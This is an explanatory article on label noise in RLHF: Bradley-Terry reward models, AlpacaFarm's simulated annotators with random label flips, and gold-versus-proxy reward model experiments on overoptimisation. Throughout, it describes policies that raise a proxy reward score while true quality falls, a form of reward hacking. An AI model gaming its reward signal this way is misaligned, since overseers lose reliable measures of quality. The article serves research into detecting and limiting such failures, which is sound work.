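# Simulated noisy annotators and gold reward models as tests of label-error detection

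## Rater labels, truth and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. These people are called raters (many papers call them labelers or annotators), and their judgements are called labels. A second model, the reward model, learns from the labels to score any response with a single number, and developers then train the language model to give responses that score highly. Raters make mistakes, which can pass through the reward model into the language model's behaviour.

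Some researchers hope to catch these mistakes by measuring how uncertain the reward model is. If it were most uncertain about the comparisons that raters got wrong, developers could send those back for review. Testing this idea requires knowing which labels are wrong, and ordinary preference data don't include that information. Researchers therefore use simulated data, in which they treat the labels from a language model or a large reward model as correct and reverse a share of them at random.

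### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. Take the prompt "When did the Great Fire of London start?" Answer A is "In 1666." Answer B is "In September 1665, in a bakery on Pudding Lane, and it burned for four days." B has the wrong year, so A is the better answer. Suppose the label marks B as better, because a rater was careless or a simulation reversed the label.

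Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by 1, and 95% when it leads by 3. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score is therefore not the probability that a response is correct.

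Training means finding scores that fit the labels. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model that could already summarise Reddit posts, gave it an extra output layer that produces one number, and adjusted the weights to make the following loss small on average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

This is logistic regression on score differences. The margin, in brackets, is the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's. Suppose a reward model trained on many other pairs scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. A correct label on the Great Fire pair gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31, while the wrong label gives a margin of −1 and a loss of 1.31. The wrong label also changes the weights more, because the gradient scales with σ(−margin), which is 0.73 for the wrong label and 0.27 for the correct one.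 Labels that contradict the model therefore move it most. This helps when the model is wrong and does harm when the label is wrong, but the loss is the same in both cases.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when raters differ for reasons the data do not record, the best-fitting scores rank responses by their average probability of winning, which may not match the ranking by average benefit. Suppose six raters in ten find B slightly more fun to read, while the other four have a history exam tomorrow and badly need the right year, which only A gives. B gets the higher score even though A has the greater average benefit.

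### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this moves the language model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the optimised model produces, they divide its probability under that model by its probability under the original and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the two models are identical.

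The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n. If all possible responses are ranked from lowest to highest score and given positions u between 0 and 1, a single draw has uniform density. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1, and averaging the logarithm of this density over best-of-n draws gives the formula. The divergence is 1.84 for 16 draws and 5.91 for 1,000, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model even when n is large.

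The derivation assumes that no response turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If the model answers the Great Fire prompt with A half the time and B the other half, then however many responses are drawn, the result is at most a model that always answers A. The divergence therefore can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Long responses hardly ever repeat, so for them the formula is close to exact unless n is enormous.

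Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights instead of filtering its output. Stiennon and colleagues rewarded each response with

r(response) − β · log[P_new(response)/P_old(response)],

where P_new and P_old are the response's probabilities under the model in training and under the original. On average the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence, hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model trained. The ideal solution has a closed form: multiply each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescale. With A and B equally likely at the start and A ahead by 1, A ends up with 73% of the probability at β = 1 and with more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A small β means hard optimisation.

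Stiennon and colleagues varied β to produce models optimised to different degrees against a reward model, then asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This stage, where the score still rises while the quality it stands for falls, is called overoptimisation. In simulations, a gold reward model replaces the human judges, and the researchers define its scores as the truth. The proxy is the reward model that learns from the resulting labels, and the language model is optimised against it.

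### Two gaps

The rater gap is the difference between the labels raters give and the true labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalises it for the related case in which each response has its own rating. The paper defines a true preference r*, which nobody observes, an observed rating r, and an error probability ρ(x) = P(r ≠ r* | x), which may differ from one item x to the next. For example, a tired rater will make mistakes more often on a long medical answer than on the date of a fire. The Great Fire pair, labelled B when the true label is A, is an example of the rater gap.

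The proxy gap is a separate gap, between the proxy's scores and the truth. Wrong labels can widen it, but it can exist even when every label is right, because a proxy learns from a limited number of pairs, each label records which response won but not by how much, and optimisation pushes the language model towards responses unlike any in the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a gold reward model label every pair, always in favour of the response with the higher gold score, so their experiments had no rater gap. The proxy gap remained, and the gold score still eventually fell under optimisation.

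Both gaps are usually present in human labels. Earlier work on summaries had reported that labelers and researchers meant different things by quality, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so their judgments are an imperfect substitute for the truth. The reward model's preferences also differed from those of human judges. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edited version about three quarters of the time and the largest reward model about two thirds.

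People confuse the gaps because in both cases the optimised model gets worse while its score improves, but the remedies differ. Developers could close the rater gap with a perfect detector of label errors, but the proxy could still fail in the way Gao and colleagues observed.

### What real labels cannot settle

Suppose a researcher has only the label and the proxy's scores for the Great Fire pair. There are four possible cases.

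| Labelled winner | Higher proxy score | Visible without the truth | Visible once A is known to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | agreement | no error |
| B | A | disagreement | the label is wrong |
| A | B | disagreement | the proxy is wrong |
| B | B | agreement | both are wrong |

If the proxy disagrees with a label, either could be at fault, and even when they agree, both may be wrong. The label also cannot show whether the proxy was right to be very unsure about a pair, because the label could itself be wrong.

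Standard evaluations have the same problem. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that report their own uncertainty, counts a prediction as true when the labelled winner gets the higher score, and as confident when the uncertainty intervals around the two scores do not overlap. A reward model that confidently scores "In 1666" above the labelled winner would therefore fall in the worst category, confident and false. This is a sensible way to grade models when the labels are trusted, but it cannot show whether uncertainty helps find untrustworthy labels.

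Software that searches for suspicious labels also can't confirm that they are wrong without a known truth to check them against. Pan and colleagues ran one such tool, Cleanlab, over public preference datasets, which contain no such truth. The share of items it flagged ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% in SHP. These are rates of suspected error; an actual error rate of 48% would make SHP's labels barely more accurate than coin tosses.

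This difficulty disappears when the gap is known, because the researcher has true labels to compare with the training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the reward model trains on deliberately corrupted ratings and is tested on uncorrupted ones. These "clean" ratings still contain any mistakes the original raters made. A synthetic rater gap goes further, with machines producing the truth, the rater and the errors. AlpacaFarm, for instance, uses prompted language models as simulated annotators in place of human raters and reverses some of their labels at random. The share reversed, called the flip rate (ε), is usually 25%. Every reversed label is recorded, so a researcher can check whether the reward model's uncertainty is higher for those labels.

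### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty comes in two kinds, and a flipped label does not produce both equally. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate them in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so nobody can say how a fair coin will land, however much they study it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can remove it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up.

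A common way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is to train several reward models with different random seeds. Let p be a model's predicted probability that A wins. The variance of a label is the variance of p across the models (epistemic) plus the average of p(1 − p) over the models (aleatoric). If p is 50% for both of two models, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If p is 90% for one and 10% for the other, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic.

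In practice, researchers often use the ensemble variance, which measures how much the models' scores for one response differ. This variance can be large even when the models agree on every comparison. Training depends only on the differences between scores, so two models can agree on those differences while their scores are ten points apart. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero.

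*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, lists label noise among the standard sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Random label flips are noise of this kind, so no model can predict them before the labels arrive. Once a label is available, it can be compared with the model's ranking. If the model ranks A well above B but the label names B, the margin is negative, which is a reason to suspect the label. This can happen even when the model is quite certain about the pair. Uncertainty about a pair and disagreement with its label are therefore separate signals, and a test of error detection has to specify which one it uses.

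Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible) also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the data can eliminate uncertainty that was irreducible without it. Similarly, rater errors that look random given only the text might become partly predictable from how long each rater took. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for using the two terms to cover more than two concepts.

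The most awkward case for rater errors comes from Young (2026), *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, where all training labels come from a region in which they are coin flips, while the question concerns another region, in which a single hidden bit fixes the answer. More data from the first region doesn't help, but one label from the second settles the question. Raters can put a reward model in a similar position. If the Pudding Lane detail misleads them all, a thousand more of their labels will reduce the model's uncertainty about what raters choose but add no information about the year of the fire, which an encyclopedia would supply. Ensemble variance may not reveal the problem. Young proves that in one training regime it shrinks to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains. In another, the one closest to an ordinary ensemble trained once on one dataset, it reflects the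 random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale.

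## How AlpacaFarm simulates noisy annotators

AlpacaFarm, released in May 2023, was meant to be a cheap stand-in for human feedback, so that researchers could develop training methods without paying for weeks of labelling. It was not meant to catch raters' mistakes. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) argued that a good stand-in has to copy people's inconsistency as well as their preferences, so it added random label flips. Researchers who work on noisy labels have since borrowed the flips, often without the rest of the design.

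### Thirteen annotators and a coin

To generate the responses in AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers. They then drew two responses from the fine-tuned model for each of another 10,000 instructions, and a simulated annotator chose between them.

The simulated annotator is a pool of 13 annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Annotators that share a model differ mainly in their prompts, which vary in the number of worked examples, the number of pairs per query and the format of the answer. Two of the GPT-4 prompts contain an explicit preference, one for long responses and one for short. Every annotator also samples its answers with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Most of the variety still comes from the underlying model.

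Some of the labels are forced choices. ChatGPT often produced answers like "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences", even when prompted to choose. Dubois and colleagues lowered the probability of words like "Neither" and "Both" to get a usable label. They also shuffled the order of the two responses, because the models tended to favour whichever came first.

For the training labels, AlpacaFarm then reversed the pool's choice 25% of the time. It labeled each pair using either the pool or a fair coin, with equal probability. The coin contradicts the pool half the time, which gives the 25% rate. If the pool would choose A for the Great Fire pair, the training label is A with probability 75%. Because only about half the pairs need the pool, the price of 1,000 labels falls from $12 to $6, compared with $300 for human labels.

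This shortcut makes label errors harder to study. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 5,000 get a random label, and about 2,500 of those labels differ from the one the pool would have given. Nobody knows which 2,500, because the pool was never queried on these pairs. A researcher who needs a list of the reversed labels has to query the pool on every pair and apply the random flips afterwards, which gives up the saving (about $60 for the whole dataset, at 2023 prices).

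### How closely the labels match people's

Dubois and colleagues used two measures to compare the simulated labels with those of crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Agreement is how often a single label matches the majority of three human labels. Variance, their term for inconsistency, is how often a single label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. Random labels would have a variance of 0.5.

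| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out human | 66% | 0.35 |
| Pool without flips | 65% | 0.26 |
| Pool with 25% flips | 57.5% (calculated) | 0.43 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.1 |

The training labels match the human majority 57.5% of the time because half come from the pool, which matches it 65% of the time, and half come from coin tosses, which match it 50% of the time. This is lower than the agreement from always picking the longer response. Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the documentation for the successor tool AlpacaEval, lists an "annotator" that does this and agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time.

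The comparison slightly understates how useful the randomly flipped labels are, though. Random errors average out over many pairs, so a reward model can still learn the pool's preferences from labels that are individually unreliable. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the bias from the length rule.

The comparison also depends on how the human annotators were selected. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' answers on a test of 25 questions. They chose those questions because most of the researchers had agreed on them. Later they dropped a rater whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may well have been clicking at random, but removing people who disagree with GPT-4 makes the remaining group look more like GPT-4.

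The simulated annotators share some of the crowdworkers' preferences. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the simulated annotators. Dubois and colleagues count this as a success, because they wanted models trained in the simulator to behave like models trained on human labels. It is less welcome for research on rater errors, because if preferring length is sometimes a mistake, the simulated annotators make that mistake too, and a record of which labels were flipped won't show it.

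### Why a quarter of the labels

Agreement and variance didn't settle the flip rate. Dubois and colleagues settled it by looking at overoptimisation.

AlpacaFarm trained one proxy reward model on human labels, another on the noisy pool's labels and a third on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. It then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured the win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which a judge preferred the model's response to Davinci003's. With both the human labels and the noisy pool's labels, the win rate rose and then fell. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n did best at around 16 draws. With the GPT-4 labels, the win rate kept climbing, so a developer who trusted that simulator would have optimised far too long. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better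 than PPO with the GPT-4 labels, the reverse of the result with human labels.

Each curve was evaluated differently, however. People evaluated the models trained on human labels, the pool without flips evaluated the models trained on the noisy pool, and the GPT-4 prompt evaluated the models trained on its own labels. The third curve therefore shows that optimisation kept improving the models as measured by the GPT-4 prompt, but people might not have preferred the results.

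An ablation separated the effect of the annotator pool from that of the random label flips. The researchers ran best-of-n with labels from the pool of 13 annotators and from the single GPT-4 prompt, each with and without flips. The win rate kept rising for both sources without flips, but both showed overoptimisation when flips were added, and it was stronger for the pool. Most of the effect therefore comes from the flips and little from the pool.

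The researchers also tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. They chose 25% because it was the smallest of these that produced overoptimisation, not because they had measured how often people reverse their own judgements.

The variance figures suggest that the 25% flip rate is too high as an estimate of human inconsistency. Suppose a label from the pool has an 80% chance of matching the pool's more common choice on each pair. The chance that it differs from the majority of three other labels is then 0.26, which matches the reported variance. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the 80% to 65%, and the same calculation gives 0.43, again matching the reported variance. The human figure of 0.35 would require a flip rate of about 12%, though it could be as high as 15% if the pool is unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. Both rates are below 17.5%, which was too low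 to produce overoptimisation in the simulator.

So no single flip rate matches both people's inconsistency and the effect of optimising against their labels. Something other than random inconsistency probably contributes to the decline with human labels. For example, some human preferences may be hard for a 7-billion-parameter reward model to learn. In slides from later in 2023, Dubois and colleagues state without qualification that noisy human feedback leads to overoptimisation, but the original paper presents this only as a hypothesis about part of the effect.

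Other estimates don't support the 25% figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. But the share of suspect labels Pan and colleagues found varied so widely between datasets that one number could hardly describe human raters in general.

Overoptimisation can occur without flips, as Gao and colleagues found. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with proxies trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 examples, with and without 25% flips, using an AlpacaFarm reward model as gold. Best-of-n could overoptimise even the proxies trained without flips, and both flips and smaller training sets made this worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports that overoptimisation began earlier on 20,000 relabelled AlpacaFarm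 pairs than on a larger dataset. AlpacaFarm's proxies had only 10,000 pairs, half of them labelled at random, so the rate at which flips start to matter may be quite different for a larger dataset.

The curve can also change over time. AlpacaFarm's proxies learn from one fixed batch of labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same benchmark but retrained the reward model in several rounds with fresh labels. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, as the reward models came closer to the simulated truth.

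### A realistic simulator trains a worse model

AlpacaFarm is meant for choosing between training methods, which developers then rerun on human labels. It works well for this purpose. Across the tested systems, the rankings by simulated and human win rate had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that Dubois and colleagues had not trained themselves. Training settings transfer less well than rankings. The best KL penalty for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 in simulation.

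Dubois and colleagues tested whether a model trained in the simulator could be released as is, without training on human labels, by having people judge its outputs.

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model, before any preference training | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy pool's labels | 43% |

The noisy pool reproduced the human curve, but people liked the model trained on it no better than the starting model. The GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce the curve at all, yet it trained a better model. Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A simulator for testing methods should contain the difficulties that arise in practice, including random errors. But damaging the labels on purpose makes little sense if the aim is to train a good model, so AlpacaEval leaves the flips out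 by default and offers a 25% rate as an option.

Still, the GPT-4 labels were five points short of human labels, and Stanford CRFM's release announcement, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), warns that this kind of transfer "can be brittle".

The 43% looks worse next to the simulator's own figures. When the judge was the pool without flips, which serves as the truth in the simulator, PPO in simulation raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. A researcher working only inside AlpacaFarm would have recorded this gain of ten points, but human judges saw no improvement.

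### What counts as the truth

AlpacaFarm treats the choices of its pool of 13 simulated annotators, before any labels are flipped, as the ground truth. It uses this pool to evaluate the finished models, and flips some of the pool's choices to produce the training labels. The synthetic rater gap is the difference between the training labels and the unflipped choices.

Even inside the simulator, the true label for a pair could be defined as either the answer the pool happened to give when a researcher asked or the answer it would give most often. On the first definition, 25% of the training labels are wrong. On the second, taking the 80% estimate from above, 35% are wrong, because the pool sometimes gives its less frequent answer even before any labels are randomly flipped. A test of error detection that checks only the recorded flips would count many of those less frequent answers as correct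 and penalise a detector for flagging them.

Dubois and colleagues describe the flips as unbiased, and say that the pool represents the same underlying preferences with or without them. This is right in the sense that the flips never change which output is the favourite. If the pool would choose A with probability p without flips, the training label is A with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, which is above one half exactly when p is. The same formula applies to win rates, so the flips never change the order of the models either.

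The flips weaken the preference. If the pool chooses A over B 90% of the time, A is preferred in only 70% of the training labels, and 60% becomes 55%. Statisticians call a measurement unbiased when it is right on average. By that standard the flips are biased for every pair that isn't an even split, so "symmetric" would be a better word than "unbiased".

Random label flips also bias the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss for the label as given, minus half the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the unflipped labels.

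A bigger problem is that the random flips add symmetric noise around the simulated pool's preferences, which differ from the crowdworkers' preferences. Dubois and colleagues compared the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human labels. The two differed on 38% of pairs without flips and on 35% with them. (Random flips should increase disagreement, so the small drop is probably chance.) Some of the disagreement arises because a majority of four labels is unstable, and the AlpacaEval documentation warns that the measure probably overstates the true bias. But collecting more labels from the pool would only estimate the pool's preferences more precisely.

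There is also little reason to expect the remaining difference to be random. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, compared a vision-language model's preferences with people's and found identifiable patterns in their disagreements. It concluded that methods built for random flips don't suit this kind of error.

Crowdworkers' labels aren't the truth about quality either. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy, the AlpacaEval team found that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy. Stanford CRFM acknowledges in its announcement that nobody knows how much of the improvement in win rates came from style. On the Great Fire pair, a crowdworker and a GPT-4 annotator might both pick B, the longer answer with the wrong year. AlpacaFarm would then record B as the truth and count a coin toss that gave A as an error.

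### Later uses and other kinds of noise

Several later papers flip labels at random but don't use AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators. *PORT* (2026), which gives individual words in a response different weights during training, used AlpacaFarm data, treated a large human preference model as gold and flipped 30% of the labels "to simulate noisy annotations". With LLaMA2-7B, its method reached a gold score of 3.82, 0.40 higher than the best method that weights whole responses. This is evidence that the method is robust to random flips, but it doesn't show how the method would cope with the mistakes people make. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped 0% to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, on top of any mistakes already in them.

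Replacing AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators with a gold reward model and random flips changes which pairs get mislabeled. A uniform random flip is as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one. The pool's members can also disagree on close pairs while agreeing on easy ones, which makes errors slightly more common on close pairs. Without the pool, errors are equally likely on all pairs.

In other simulators, the amount of noise depends on the two responses being compared. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) scores both responses with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and draws the winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the simulated rater seldom chooses a response that scores far lower. *DxHF* (2025) uses a similar rule with an adjustable setting for how consistently the annotator picks the better response.

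Both rules still assume that a rater is more reliable when the difference in quality is larger. That assumption fails for the Great Fire pair, where A is clearly better but the raters choose B because it has more detail. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the chance of a flip from features of the pair, which could in principle include length. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates annotators who can have their own biases. In some runs they share a bias, because the researchers pick a wrong label for each item in advance as a distractor for different annotators.

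Disagreement between raters may not all be noise. The human variance of 0.35 in AlpacaFarm comes from different people labelling the same pair, so it combines real differences of opinion with each person's own inconsistency. Only the inconsistency resembles random noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories. Most of the disagreements came from causes such as vague instructions or differences in the style of the responses. Two people who read a vague instruction differently can consistently disagree without either making a mistake.

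## How gold and proxy reward models are set against each other

AlpacaFarm's designers deliberately put errors in its training labels. In October 2022, seven months before AlpacaFarm's release, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a simulation with no wrong labels, and their optimised models still eventually got worse. Later researchers reused Gao's design, sometimes also flipping labels at random.

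### A gold model labels every pair

Gao and colleagues simulated human judgements mainly because of cost. Tracking how quality changes under optimisation takes many measurements, and people would have had to compare responses for each one. They instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The researchers used the gold model's scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses from a language model, then trained proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. The researchers left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than guessing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked its gold score. They scaled gold scores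 to have a standard deviation of 1, with the language model's average before optimisation set to 0.

Every label agrees with the gold model, so this design has no rater gap. Any decline in the gold score must therefore come from the proxy gap.

Because the labels don't record how large each win was, a proxy can become badly overconfident about close pairs. Gao and colleagues corrected for this afterwards by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit labels that reflected the gold model's confidence. They also tried sampling labels from the gold model's win probabilities, which would have created a rater gap, but the results were noisier.

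One large batch of responses is enough to estimate best-of-n results for every value of n, even with tens of thousands of draws, so sampling doesn't have to be repeated for each n. The researchers draw N responses once, sort them by proxy score, and weight each response's gold score by the probability that the response would have the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n. For the response ranked i-th from the bottom, this probability is C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three responses and n = 2, for example, the top response has a weight of 2/3, the middle one 1/3 and the bottom one 0.

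The gold score follows a regular pattern only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, it can fall and rise as the number of draws increases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 draws, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

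### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score initially rises, and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the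 peak's distance.

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n reaches it with about 148 draws.

| Draws | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Sixteen draws achieve 90% of the possible gain. After its peak, the gain declines slowly. It is only 5% below the peak at 1,000 draws, and it would take about 24 million draws to disappear. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 draws could easily conclude that the curve levels off.

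The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimise. Their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

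The best-of-n formula is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws well. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which makes the gold score's peak higher and puts it further out. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every proxy size, and only β changed.

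More training data also helped, but the pattern was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes performed close to guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss on held-out pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

The language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

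### What independent noise can do

One might explain the decline by saying that proxy scores are noisy and that hard optimisation picks out the responses with the luckiest noise. Gao and colleagues proved that this isn't enough, at least for well-behaved noise. Let X be the gold score and let the proxy score be X + Z, where Z is noise that has nothing to do with X. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

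E[X | proxy score = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

X and the proxy score X + Z are jointly normal, so the best prediction of X from the proxy score is a straight line. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy score. The noise Z is independent of X, so the covariance is Var(X).

If the gold score and the noise have equal variances, the slope is one half, and a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. Half of the apparent gain from selecting high proxy scores is therefore noise. More noise flattens the line, but the slope stays positive, so the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for noise of any shape, provided that the noise stays within a very narrow range.

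Their gold scores did fall, so the cause was either another kind of noise or something other than noise. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation. Optimisation moves the language model towards responses unlike those in the training data, where what the proxy learned may no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They attribute β mostly to failures of this kind, and part of α to noise. This interpretation is reasonable, but they didn't run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

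The conditions on the noise matter because independent noise, if it is rare and large, can temporarily reverse the gains from drawing more responses. Suppose gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy is perfect, except that a glitch adds 100 points to a random 1% of responses, regardless of quality. With 10 draws, a glitched response rarely appears, and the average gold score of the selected response is about 1.4. With 100 draws, one usually appears and is selected whatever its quality, so the average drops to 1.1. With 1,000 draws, there are about ten glitched responses and the best of them is selected, so the average rises back to 1.5.

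Optimising against a proxy can also permanently erase the gains in true quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the expected true quality of responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If very large errors are rare enough (rarer than under any exponential distribution), expected quality also grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and quality is much less so, expected quality falls back to the average for unoptimised responses, because an extreme proxy score then almost always comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about quality.

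To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests that the errors aren't heavy-tailed. This evidence is indirect because nobody knew the true quality of the responses. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors probably depend on quality, in which case their guarantee of ever-growing quality doesn't apply.

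Flipped labels could still do harm. Z is noise in the scores of individual responses, whereas AlpacaFarm's noise is in the training labels, from which the proxy generalises. If several random flips happen to favour answers with invented street names, the proxy may score all such answers too highly, and optimisation will then select for them. Random label errors can therefore become systematic score errors, which the formula doesn't cover.

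### Does overoptimisation need label noise?

In Stanford CRFM's AlpacaFarm, best-of-n overoptimised only when the labels contained random flips, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI saw overoptimisation without any flips. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) helps connect the two results. It rebuilt Gao and colleagues' design with open models, used AlpacaFarm's reward model trained on human labels as gold, and compared clean labels with labels of which 25% were flipped.

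The 25% figure was chosen because human annotators disagree on roughly 25% to 40% of pairs. But two raters who each err independently with probability ε disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs, so these disagreement rates correspond to individual error rates of about 15% to 28%.

| | Gao and colleagues | Stanford CRFM (AlpacaFarm) | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 90,000 | 10,000 | 46,000 |
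| Proxy parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion |
| Most draws in best-of-n | 60,000 | 1,024 | 12,500 |
| KL divergence at that point | 10.0 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Evaluator | average gold score | simulated annotators' win rate against Davinci003 | average gold score |
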